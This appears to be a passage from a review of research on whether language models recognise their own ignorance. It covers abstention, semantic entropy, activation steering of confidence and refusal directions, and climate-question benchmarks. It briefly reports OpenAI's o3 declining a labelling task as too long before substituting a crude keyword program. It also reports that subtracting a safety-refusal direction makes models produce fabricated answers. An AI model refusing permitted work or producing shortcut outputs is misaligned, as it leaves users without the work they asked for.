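In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupt the model from outside without changing it. They compared how four models reasoned about complete and incomplete maths problems and found 102 phrases that signal doubt, such as "impossible to determine". A program counts these phrases as the model writes and checks the count every 250 tokens.

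One of their two rules stops the model when the phrases come much faster than they do on sound questions. If the average gap between phrases on sound questions is μ tokens, with a standard deviation of σ, the program expects t/μ phrases after t tokens. It compares this with the actual number, N:

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

Suppose μ and σ are both 100. After 1,000 tokens, the expected count is 10 phrases. If the program has counted 20, Z is about 3.2, which would be very unusual on a sound question, so the program stops the model. The system can then abstain or ask the user for the missing detail.

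The other rule sets its limit from measurements, without a formula for what is unusual. The program records the highest density of doubtful phrases that the model reached on each of, say, 99 sound questions. It ranks these 99 values from lowest to highest and uses the 95th as the limit. The chance of interrupting the model on a new sound question is then at most 5%, if the question is of the same kind as the 99.

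In tests on 12 reasoning models, the rules reduced unnecessary reasoning on faulty questions and rarely interrupted sound ones. The gains were largest in maths. The 5% guarantee covers only needless interruptions, not how many faulty questions the program will miss. If a model assumed a 5-metre ladder without comment, the program would miss the fault because it would have nothing to count.

### Searching for answers that don't exist

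Retrieval can help when a model lacks knowledge, but it can't find an answer that nobody has. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, the models correctly answered 68.8% of the answerable questions, up from 55.5% without it, but abstained on 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%.

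More than half of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight dropped by only about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. Search therefore does modest harm in most of these models. Their low abstention rate on underspecified questions is a bigger concern. On questions such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the American state, they abstained 28% of the time without search and 22% with it.

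OpenAI's o4-mini kept getting worse at abstaining as the researchers allowed it more searches, up to 19, while its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven.

Xie and colleagues suggest that models answer unanswerable questions partly because web pages and encyclopedias mostly record what is known and rarely state that a question has no answer. Of the documents the models retrieved for unanswerable questions, only 13–22% indicated that the question couldn't be answered. Models abstained about 90% of the time or more when every relevant document did so, but less than 20% of the time when every relevant document seemed to support an answer. The two cases may involve different sorts of question, so the documents might not explain the whole gap. When the researchers added documents to the searchable collection that described the questions as unanswerable, abstention rose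 by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search tool ranked those documents too low.

Instructions worked better. Telling six of the models that abstaining was acceptable raised their abstention from 50% to 60%. Showing them examples raised it to 63%, and having them first judge whether a question was answerable raised it to 61.5%. Each method lowered accuracy on the answerable questions by less than 2 points.

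GPT-4o-mini also became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a run of answerable ones. Someone who has asked a chatbot several factual questions about emissions may therefore be more likely to get an unsupported answer if they then ask about Ireland's climate after an overshoot.

A model that searches for the effects of an overshoot on Ireland will find many pages about Ireland, warming and ocean currents, but possibly none that answers the question. It could still write a plausible reply from them. The system should check whether any source addresses the question and, if none does, report what it searched for.

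### Facts that have changed

Search is more useful when an answer exists but has changed since a model was trained. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, tests how chatbots handle such facts. The charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many replies were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics, but some presented old information as current.

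The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and gives examples. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly payment for asylum seekers as £8.86, which the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025. Several chatbots correctly answered that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but on other days they answered 2022.

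Gemini made a different mistake when asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026. It took the total up to and including 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals to get 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August. Using an official figure for the half-year would have avoided the error.

Some questions were also underspecified. Several chatbots gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. The football question has a similar problem, because someone thinking of the men's team would expect 1966.

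Chris Morris, who runs the charity, told TRT Haber that the main problem was tone. The chatbots sounded equally confident whether an answer was correct, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet, so readers couldn't tell from the wording which answers to check. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes research by the Open Data Institute, which warns that people follow bad advice from automated systems partly because they overlook signs of error.

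Morris wants chatbots to check live official sources for facts that change, and to name those sources. That would help with the prime minister and the asylum payment. Including a date would also help, because someone who reads "£9.95 a week since June 2025" can see how old the figure is and decide whether to look for a newer one.

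## Experiments on whether language models detect their own ignorance

In the ladder problem, s1.1 wrote that a measurement was missing and then answered anyway. Most confident errors come without such a remark, but the model may still contain a sign that its answer is a guess. Researchers have looked for this sign in how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly, and in the numbers it computes before it answers.

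### Asking the same question ten times

A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three dates for one birthday. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this variation to measure uncertainty. The system samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

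Suppose someone asks when a small town finished its sea wall, and ten samples give four different years:

| Meaning | Answers | Share (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | "1962", "In 1962", "It dates from 1962", "The council finished it in 1962" | 0.4 |
| 1958 | "1958", "In 1958", "The wall was ready by 1958" | 0.3 |
| 1971 | "1971", "In 1971" | 0.2 |
| 1949 | "1949" | 0.1 |

The entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the groups:

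0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 1.85 bits

The entropy of the ten answers would be 0 bits if they all agreed and 3.32 bits if they all differed. If nine answers were 1962 and one was 1958, it would be 0.47 bits. A designer could have the system abstain when the entropy is above a set limit, such as 1 bit.

The grouping matters because all ten answers are worded differently. A program that compared only the wording would report the maximum of 3.32 bits, and it would do the same for a model that gave the right year in ten different ways.

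In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared semantic entropy with a simpler measure, the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. They tested three open models on three sets of factual questions and withheld the same number of answers with each measure. On average, 85% of the answers withheld for high semantic entropy were wrong, compared with 59% of those withheld for low probability.

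Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time. A model whose training text ended before July 2026 may well name Keir Starmer as the British prime minister in all ten samples. The entropy is then zero even though the answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only arbitrary wrong answers, which they call confabulations. Repeating a widespread myth or an outdated fact isn't arbitrary. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests using semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinics, since it works with different models and needs no retraining. But the gate could let through a recommendation for a treatment that doctors abandoned after the model was trained.

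High entropy in a model's answers can come from an ambiguous question rather than ignorance. If a model answers "yes" five times and "no" five times when asked whether global warming is reversible, it may only have interpreted the question as being about temperature in some answers and sea level in others.

### The "can't answer" pathway

A language model processes text in layers, each of which computes thousands of numbers called activations. Anthropic's researchers break these down into features, which are patterns that respond to a recognisable concept such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. They can strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the model's answer changes.

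Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a person asks the model something. When the question is about a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers. The name "Michael Batkin" is unfamiliar, so nothing suppresses them, and the model replies that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features themselves, the model fairly consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

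The same thing can happen without any intervention if the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the features for known names were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked about a less famous colleague.

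This would explain why a half-familiar name is riskier than an unknown one. The pathway responds to whether the model recognises the name, which is only a rough guide to whether it has the particular fact. If topics work the same way as names, a topic as familiar as "global warming" might switch off the default even when the question is one nobody can answer yet, such as what Ireland's climate would be like after an overshoot.

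That is a guess based on a few examples about people, and the explanation is incomplete even for those. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions that worked were much stronger than the activity the researchers saw in ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needs several hours to interpret the result for even a short prompt.

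### Does confidence control abstention?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested a larger number of questions in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). The study has four phases.

In the first phase, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions that the researchers had turned into multiple choice, with four options and no way to abstain. It got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each chosen option, after using 1,000 other questions to roughly calibrate these probabilities.

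In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would skip. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its wording and subject, or how easily a search could find relevant documents. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, which would be the right threshold if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 3.3 points.

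However, GPT-4o wasn't very good at choosing when to abstain. Per 100 questions, its abstentions replaced about 23 wrong answers and 34 right ones, so its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. Withholding the answers with the lowest confidence scores should have worked better. On the questions used for the adjustment, the right answer had the higher score in about 90% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the scores ranked the test answers equally well, withholding the 56.6% with the lowest scores would have raised accuracy on the rest to more than 80%.

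The third phase tested whether changing the internal signal changes the decision. This requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers used Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 high-confidence answers and over 25 low-confidence answers, all of them correct. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of activations. The researchers then used a technique called activation steering, adding this direction to the model's activations or subtracting it while the model answered 500 other questions.

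| Steering | Abstained | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| None | 28.2% | – |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Steering clearly controls abstention, but the table also shows that the signal is only weakly related to whether an answer is correct. Between the two steering extremes, the model gave about 60 more answers per 100 questions, and about half of those extra answers were correct. The answers it had withheld were therefore only slightly less accurate than the ones it gave.

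The researchers found the same weakness when they tried to predict correctness directly from Gemma's activations just before it answered. A right answer scored higher than a wrong one in only 59% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. They conclude that the model abstains because of its internal confidence and has no special access to whether its answer is correct.

"Confidence" may also be the wrong name for what they changed. They sorted the 50 answers by the model's confidence in its best option minus its confidence in the option to abstain, so the resulting direction may partly represent readiness to answer. If it does, it's less surprising that adding it reduces abstention.

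In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain below a stated confidence, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. All four models they analysed, which also included DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, abstained more as the threshold rose, though Gemma did so only after the researchers reworded the instructions. None followed the rule exactly. For GPT-4o, the stated threshold at which it was equally likely to answer and abstain was roughly:

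threshold = 1.8 × confidence − 98

A model that followed the instructions perfectly would have a threshold equal to its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's threshold was about 46%, so it often abstained when the instructions required an answer. A developer who states a required confidence in the instructions should therefore measure the result and adjust the number.

The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in the second phase. The finding that models use confidence to abstain therefore covers only models that abstained more often.

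### Why a model answers anyway

All the questions in that study had answers. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside a model when a question has no answer. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of 1,000 questions, each set mixing answerable and unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions included those that Amayuelas and colleagues collected, questions about a passage that lacks the answer, and questions that require several documents, one of which the researchers had removed.

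Before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible word. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among words that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that would begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". A positive margin favours answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

The margin was higher for an answerable question than for an unanswerable one in 81% of pairs on average, so it distinguished the two fairly well. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions and towards abstaining on 32% of the answerable ones.

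To find out where the margin comes from, the researchers strengthened and weakened parts of each model and measured the effect. Typically, about 5% of the parts had most of the influence. The parts that pushed the model towards answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that pushed it towards abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B still had a margin of +3.25 after the correction from these later parts.

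Strengthening the abstaining parts reduced unsupported answers from about 30% to 20%, but raised needless abstentions from 32% to about 42%. Strengthening the answering parts had the opposite effect. This is much the same trade-off as moving a confidence threshold, and it doesn't make the model better at telling questions it should answer from those it shouldn't.

The account of early commitment and late correction is probably too simple. Removing the parts that supposedly favour answering made the models answer more often. Those parts seem to carry much of the information about whether a question is answerable, in addition to any influence they have towards answering it.

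Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to decide from the contributions of the influential parts whether the model should answer. It made the right choice on 81.4% of the test questions, compared with 69.2% for the model's own margin, and reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar network trained on randomly chosen parts did no better than the margin. HaMI, an earlier detector that uses a model's full activations, reached about 79%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on finding this particular circuit.

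*Abstention geometry*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar separation in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's representation of whether a question has an answer is distinct from its tendency to abstain.

### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety refusals

Models also decline harmful requests, often in words similar to those they use when they lack an answer. If the same internal direction produced every kind of refusal, training a model to give one kind less often would also affect the others.

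Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons for declining to answer in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They wrote pairs of questions that differ in only one respect. For ambiguity, one question asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out and the other specifies the 2006 film. For missing knowledge, one asks who wrote an invented novel and the other asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. For safety, one requests a tutorial on picking a lock and the other requests one on planning meals. They averaged the difference in activations across 64 pairs to get a direction for each reason.

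Steering with these directions worked in the middle layers. Before steering, Qwen3-4B output 1940 as the year of an unspecified bill about the Pledge of Allegiance. After the researchers added the ambiguity direction, its output was a question about which bill the person meant. Random directions of the same size had no clear effect.

The directions also influenced each other. Qwen3-4B initially gave an uncertain answer when asked who played Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. When the researchers subtracted the *safety* direction, it named an invented actress, Emily Lacey. Weakening safety refusals so that a model declines fewer harmless requests could therefore also make confident factual errors more common.

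Cosine similarity measures the overlap between two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Two papers from autumn 2026 report very different similarities between the directions for missing knowledge and safety. Itai and colleagues found 0.19 in Qwen3-4B. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found 0.70 to 0.79 in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three were ordinary models, and three were versions with extra training in both kinds of refusal.

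Differences in method probably explain much of this gap. Son and colleagues paired the two kinds of question, for example by asking for the phone number of an invented person and of a real one. They kept only the 213 sets in which all six models declined both questions and answered two harmless variants. Their directions therefore include whatever the model does when it declines. Itai and colleagues took their knowledge and safety questions from unrelated collections and didn't require the model to decline. Son and colleagues also report the layer at which the two directions are most alike, while Itai and colleagues compare the layers at which steering worked best. Settling the matter would require running both sets of questions through the same models.

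Neither paper supports the idea that a single mechanism produces both safety refusals and knowledge refusals. Son and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise safety refusals, and it also recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that a model first determines that it will decline, and that later layers specify the reason.

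Neither of these two papers covers insufficient evidence as a reason a model can't answer. The "missing knowledge" questions are about invented people and things, and the questions in the DeepMind study all have published answers. Nguyen and colleagues included questions that nobody can answer, but didn't test whether the model represents them differently from questions that people can answer and the model can't. So a low-confidence signal can justify answering "I don't know" or running a search, but not saying that nobody knows.

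### Do the results apply to the largest models?

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, because researchers outside the big companies can inspect only models whose weights are public. Itai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method on larger models.

Some evidence suggests that the signal persists in larger models. In the model families Nguyen and colleagues tested, the larger model usually separated answerable from unanswerable questions better. Their method also improved decisions by 6.3 percentage points in two models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, on question sets that the separate network had not been trained on. In the DeepMind study, confidence predicted abstention in DeepSeek's model with 671 billion parameters, although the researchers did not steer its activations.

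The largest models therefore seem likely to contain some sign of their own ignorance, but its strength and how much of it they already use could be very different than in small models. A model that abstains well has less unused information for a separate network to exploit, so a gain of 12 points in a small model is weak evidence of how large the gain would be in a leading one.

Nguyen and colleagues measure the margin before the first word, which may be too early for a reasoning model that can write thousands of words before its answer. Steering had nearly the same effects on Qwen3-4B with and without written reasoning, which is encouraging but comes from only one small model.

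Semantic entropy needs only the model's answers, so anyone can apply it to a closed model. But generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

### Can training make a model report the signal?

Training can make a model abstain more. For example, TruthRL gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues examined whether the trained models had become better at recognising their weak answers. Of the questions on which the trained models abstained, the original model had got an average of 84.3% wrong. Semantic entropy, applied to the original model without any training, achieved 84.6%. The trained models still made fewer errors when answering the same share of questions, but mainly because they had learned to answer more questions correctly.

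Zhang and colleagues therefore propose training a model only for accuracy and leaving abstention to a separate probe, a small program that estimates from the model's activations whether an answer is right. At the same coverage, this method had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Designers can also change the probe's confidence threshold at any time, whereas the coverage of TruthRL models barely changed even when the researchers retrained them with different rewards for abstaining.

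Training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, but a probe refitted after the training could still separate right from wrong answers about as well as before. A developer who updates a model should therefore refit the probe, because the signals it was fitted to may have changed.

In the DeepMind study, the researchers also showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than the adjusted probabilities did, but they helped to predict when the model would abstain. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer. A person who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" may therefore learn more about whether it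 will stand by its answer than about whether the answer is right.

Models can report on some of their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers inserted a known concept into a model's activations and asked the model about its own state. In some scenarios, the model noticed the concept and named it correctly. But an inserted concept is artificial and fairly definite, so it may be easier to detect than doubt about a date. Researchers could test reports of doubt similarly, by steering a model's internal confidence up or down and checking whether its stated confidence changes to match. Even a faithful report would be no more accurate than the signal behind it, which in Gemma was only slightly better than chance.

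## Language models tested on climate questions

Most experiments on abstention use trivia, maths problems or questions about invented people. Climate questions differ because the IPCC has already graded much of the evidence, so a model that judges evidence poorly could still look up the grade. Since 2023, researchers have been testing how models handle climate questions.

### ChatClimate

In 2023, a team that included several IPCC authors connected GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to the more than 3,900 pages of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment. *AI-Chatbots help understand IPCC Reports* describes the resulting system, ChatClimate, as a remedy for invented and outdated answers. The program cut the reports into short passages and turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It did the same with a user's question, found the five passages with the most similar numbers, and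 gave them to GPT-4 with the question.

The team put 13 questions to three versions of the chatbot: plain GPT-4, a standalone version that had to answer only from the retrieved passages, and a hybrid version that could also use what GPT-4 had learned in training. The team's experts judged the hybrid's answers the most accurate overall. The test demonstrated the system more than it measured its accuracy, because there were so few questions and the judges belonged to the team that built it. All three versions answered that warming would reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, but their agreement is little extra evidence because GPT-4 wrote all three answers.

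One of the questions was "Will glaciers melt in Scotland?" Scotland has had no glaciers for thousands of years, but plain GPT-4 and the hybrid both answered as if it still had some. The hybrid answered that they were "very likely" to melt, but the IPCC statements it cited were about glaciers elsewhere and gave confidence levels, not likelihoods. It did label the extension to Scotland as its own knowledge, so a careful reader could see that the IPCC had not made this claim.

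The standalone version replied that it didn't have enough information about glaciers in Scotland. This was better than a confident error, and the five passages did lack that information. The reply still reflected a gap in the chatbot's knowledge, since any geologist could have told the user that Scotland has no glaciers to melt. The developers give an example of an instruction for the chatbot to tell users when it can't find the information. That may not be enough, because the search can return text that looks relevant but is about other places, as it did for the Scotland question.

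### Clear answers that left out the uncertainty

*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on 300 questions in autumn 2023. A third were popular Google searches, a third were climate myths from Skeptical Science rephrased as questions, and GPT-4 generated the rest from Wikipedia articles. The models had to answer in three or four sentences. Thirty-two raters with degrees in climate-related fields scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, with three raters for each answer.

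The table shows four of the eight qualities. Falcon 180B, an open model, had the highest accuracy of the seven.

| Quality | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Falcon 180B | GPT-4, scored without critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.39 | 4.57 |
| Accuracy | 3.48 | 3.67 | 3.81 | 4.49 |
| Completeness | 2.26 | 2.61 | 2.73 | 4.32 |
| Handling of uncertainty | 2.05 | 2.21 | 2.55 | 3.38 |

ChatGPT had the best score for clarity and the worst for uncertainty. In about 88% of ratings of ChatGPT, the raters noted that the answer should have indicated how certain the science was but didn't.

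The last column shows how much these scores depend on the method. In the main experiment, raters could read GPT-4's critiques of each answer. A separate group who saw no critiques gave GPT-4's answers much higher scores. In their ratings, most of the gap between presentation and content disappeared, but the handling of uncertainty was still clearly the weakest of the eight qualities.

The critiques did help people find real faults. When Bulian and colleagues wrote 30 answers with one deliberate fault each, a majority of the raters caught 77% of the faults with critiques and 60% without. But the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to express disagreement unless it fully agreed, and some of its objections were irrelevant. For a question about how carbon dioxide affects the mineral content of plants, GPT-4's critique was that the answer ignored uncertainty about crop yields and newly thawed farmland,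 which the question wasn't about. The answer's average score for uncertainty was 1.6.

The length limit may also have lowered the scores, since three or four sentences leave little room for caveats. But the models didn't use that room well. One answer to the question of whether an ice age is coming began with a clear "No" and then included a sentence on heatwaves, sea levels and rainfall. Describing the scoring criteria in the instructions raised GPT-4's score for uncertainty only from 2.73 to 2.92, and lowered its score for clarity from 4.34 to 4.24.

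### Predicting the IPCC's confidence levels

IPCC authors often put a confidence level in brackets at the end of a sentence. Lacombe and colleagues collected 8,094 such sentences in their CLIMATEX dataset and set aside 300 for testing. They hid the labels and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high confidence. Two years later, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) repeated the test with newer models, some of which could search the web.

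| Method | Labels correct |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 25% |
| Always answering "medium" | 33% |
| Three volunteers without climate expertise | 36.2% |
| GPT-4 with four solved examples (2023) | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without search (2025) | 48.7% |
| A small classifier trained on the other 7,794 sentences | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search (2025) | 89.3% |

Comparing the other scores with the 25% for random choice makes them look better than they are. The test set has 100 "medium" sentences, 100 "high" sentences and 50 for each of the other two answers, so a program that always answered "medium" would get a third of them right. Gemini 2.5 Pro without search covered 23% of the distance from that baseline to a perfect score, and the volunteers covered 4%.

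Gemini leads GPT-4 by only five sentences out of 300. In a test of that size, chance alone could move a score by almost 6 points either way, so the results show no clear progress between 2023 and 2025 for models without search. The classifier's lead over Gemini is also uncertain, but the classifier did about as well or better with only 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

The classifier probably learned which words tend to go with which label. When OpenAI's o3 was given all 300 sentences at once, it first replied that the task was too long. After repeated requests, it wrote a short program that chose labels by looking for certain words. The program got 40.7% right from wording alone, more than the volunteers did. One of its rules assigned "low" confidence to sentences containing "unlikely". This confuses confidence with likelihood, which the IPCC treats separately.

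#### Are the models overconfident?

Lacombe and colleagues found that all three models they tested in 2023 overstated the confidence level of "low" and "medium" sentences. On a scale from 0 for low to 3 for very high, GPT-4's answers averaged 1.06 for "low" sentences, where the correct score was 0, and 1.41 for "medium" ones, where it was 1. The model correctly identified only 5 of the 50 "low" sentences.

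Some of this would happen to any imperfect guesser. "Low" is the bottom of the scale, so every wrong guess about a "low" sentence is too high. Every wrong guess about a "very high" sentence is too low, and GPT-4's average for those sentences was 1.98 instead of 3. The average error over all four levels is a fairer test of overconfidence. By that measure, GPT-4's answers were too high by only 0.08, and the volunteers' by about 0.19.

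By this measure, several of the models in the 2025 study were clearly overconfident. GPT-4o's answers were too high by 0.28 and Llama 3 70B's by 0.44, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 0.07. Whatever the cause, errors on sentences that the IPCC graded "low" are still the most harmful to users, because someone who hears "medium confidence" about such a finding has less reason to look for the caveats.

The models could also answer "I don't know", but in 2023 they did so for at most 4% of the sentences. The instructions may have discouraged this by telling each model that it was a knowledgeable climate science assistant. In a separate check, the researchers gave the models grammatical but meaningless sentences, without mentioning climate science. GPT-3.5 declined to grade 57% of them, GPT-4 declined 25%, and Cohere's Command-XL graded them all.

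CLIMATEX tests whether a model can predict the grade a group of experts gave a sentence. Lacombe and colleagues call this a test of calibration, but it doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense, because a model could predict every IPCC label correctly and still be overconfident in its own answers.

### What longer reasoning did

The 2025 study also varied how long a model could reason before choosing a label. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, lets developers limit the number of tokens it uses to reason.

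| Limit on reasoning | Labels correct |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 41.7% |
| 64–192 tokens (best result) | 45.0% |
| 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens (the maximum) | 41.7% |

The model's average overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3% as the limit increased from zero to 384 tokens. The researchers repeated the test on 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by the strength of evidence that they cause cancer. In this second test, accuracy fell from 66.9% without reasoning to 62.4% with reasoning, and was 62.2% at the maximum limit. Overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a limit of 320 tokens.

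Lacombe and colleagues conclude that more reasoning consistently makes the model's confidence judgements worse. The climate results don't support "consistently", since accuracy was the same with the most reasoning as with none. The early gain of 10 sentences could be chance. The later drop of 28 sentences is harder to dismiss, although it is the difference between the best and worst of many settings. The increase in overconfidence is more convincing because it appeared on both sets of questions. Still, all these results come from a single model.

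Reasoning would be of limited use here because the IPCC's label depends on the underlying studies, which a model can't assess from the sentence alone, however long it reasons. It may instead produce plausible arguments for the claim, which could make the evidence seem stronger than it is. The reasoning models in AbstentionBench had a related weakness, often reasoning their way to an answer when information was missing.

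### Finding the label or judging the evidence?

Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as evidence that models understand complex scientific claims well and mainly lack access to the right information.

A simpler explanation is that the models found the labels online. The test sentences come from publicly available reports, which print the label in brackets right after the sentence. CLIMATEX is also online, labels included. The researchers don't describe any step to keep these pages out of the search results or report which pages the models used. We can therefore only infer that the models copied the labels, but there are good reasons to believe they did.

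One reason is that 89% seems too high for an independent judgement. Two IPCC author teams could reasonably choose different levels for the same evidence, and Lacombe and colleagues suspect that even climate experts might not do well on the test. It would be surprising if a model given a few search results could match the IPCC authors' choices nine times out of ten.

The 2023 results also suggest that models recall labels that were in their training text. GPT-3.5's training text ended in September 2021, after the IPCC had published the first volume of the Sixth Assessment but before the other two. Lacombe and colleagues measured how much the model's average answer rose from one confidence level to the next. Perfect answers would give 1 and random ones 0. When given solved examples, GPT-3.5 scored 0.435 on sentences from the first volume and 0.189 on sentences from the other two. They thought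 this strongly suggested recall, but the volumes cover different subjects, and the model may have known more about physical science.

If the models did copy the labels, the 89.3% measures how well they find a published grade. In that case, it doesn't show how well they would grade a claim that the IPCC hasn't graded, or whether search makes a model's own confidence more accurate. Researchers could test this by blocking the IPCC reports and the dataset while leaving the underlying studies available. Accuracy that stayed near 89% would mean the models were judging the evidence, while a fall back to about 50% would mean they had been copying the labels.

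A question-answering system may still be right to look up the IPCC's confidence label. When someone asks how confident climate scientists are that a particular change has occurred, the published label comes from IPCC scientists who have read the studies and argued over the rating. A model without search guesses that label correctly only about half the time, so replacing the label with the model's guess would give a worse answer. Looking it up also gives the user a page to check.

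However, a grade applies only to the sentence the IPCC attached it to. In the Scotland answer, the hybrid ChatClimate started from IPCC statements about other glaciers and called the melting of Scottish ones "very likely", a claim that no IPCC author had assessed. Grades from 2021 or 2022 also don't reflect later work, including much of the research on overshoot. Many questions match no graded sentence. To answer a question about Ireland's climate after an overshoot, a system has to judge the evidence, and the search result doesn't show whether it can.

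### Questions from real users

*CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google DeepMind and several universities, tested how language models answer questions that people had asked the climate chatbot ChatClimate. Six senior academics, five of them climate scientists with leading roles in major climate assessments, chose about 30 questions from the chatbot's logs for each of six topics. They classed 35.7% as answerable from authoritative sources, 35.1% as technically advanced and 29.2% as open, meaning that experts actively debate them.

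The researchers needed a marking scheme for each open-ended question. They first had 40 younger experts (mostly doctoral students and postdocs) and 17 people who run public workshops on climate change write answers with the help of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two groups then compared pairs of answers and recorded which was better and why. Gemini 2.5 Pro used these answers and comparisons to draft the marking schemes, and the senior scientists corrected them.

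The scientists were impressed by the drafts but found recurring faults. Some drafts were overconfident, which the researchers attribute to the published literature over-representing positive findings. Others failed to check whether the question made sense. One draft answering a question about keeping warming below a certain limit left out scenarios in which warming overshoots the limit and then falls back below it. A model could have omitted the possibility of reversal and still received full marks.

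When the researchers used the uncorrected drafts instead of the corrected ones, every model's overall score stayed within its margin of error. That is reassuring about the ranking, but a ranking can stay the same even if all the models share the fault that the scientists corrected.

#### How the models compared with people

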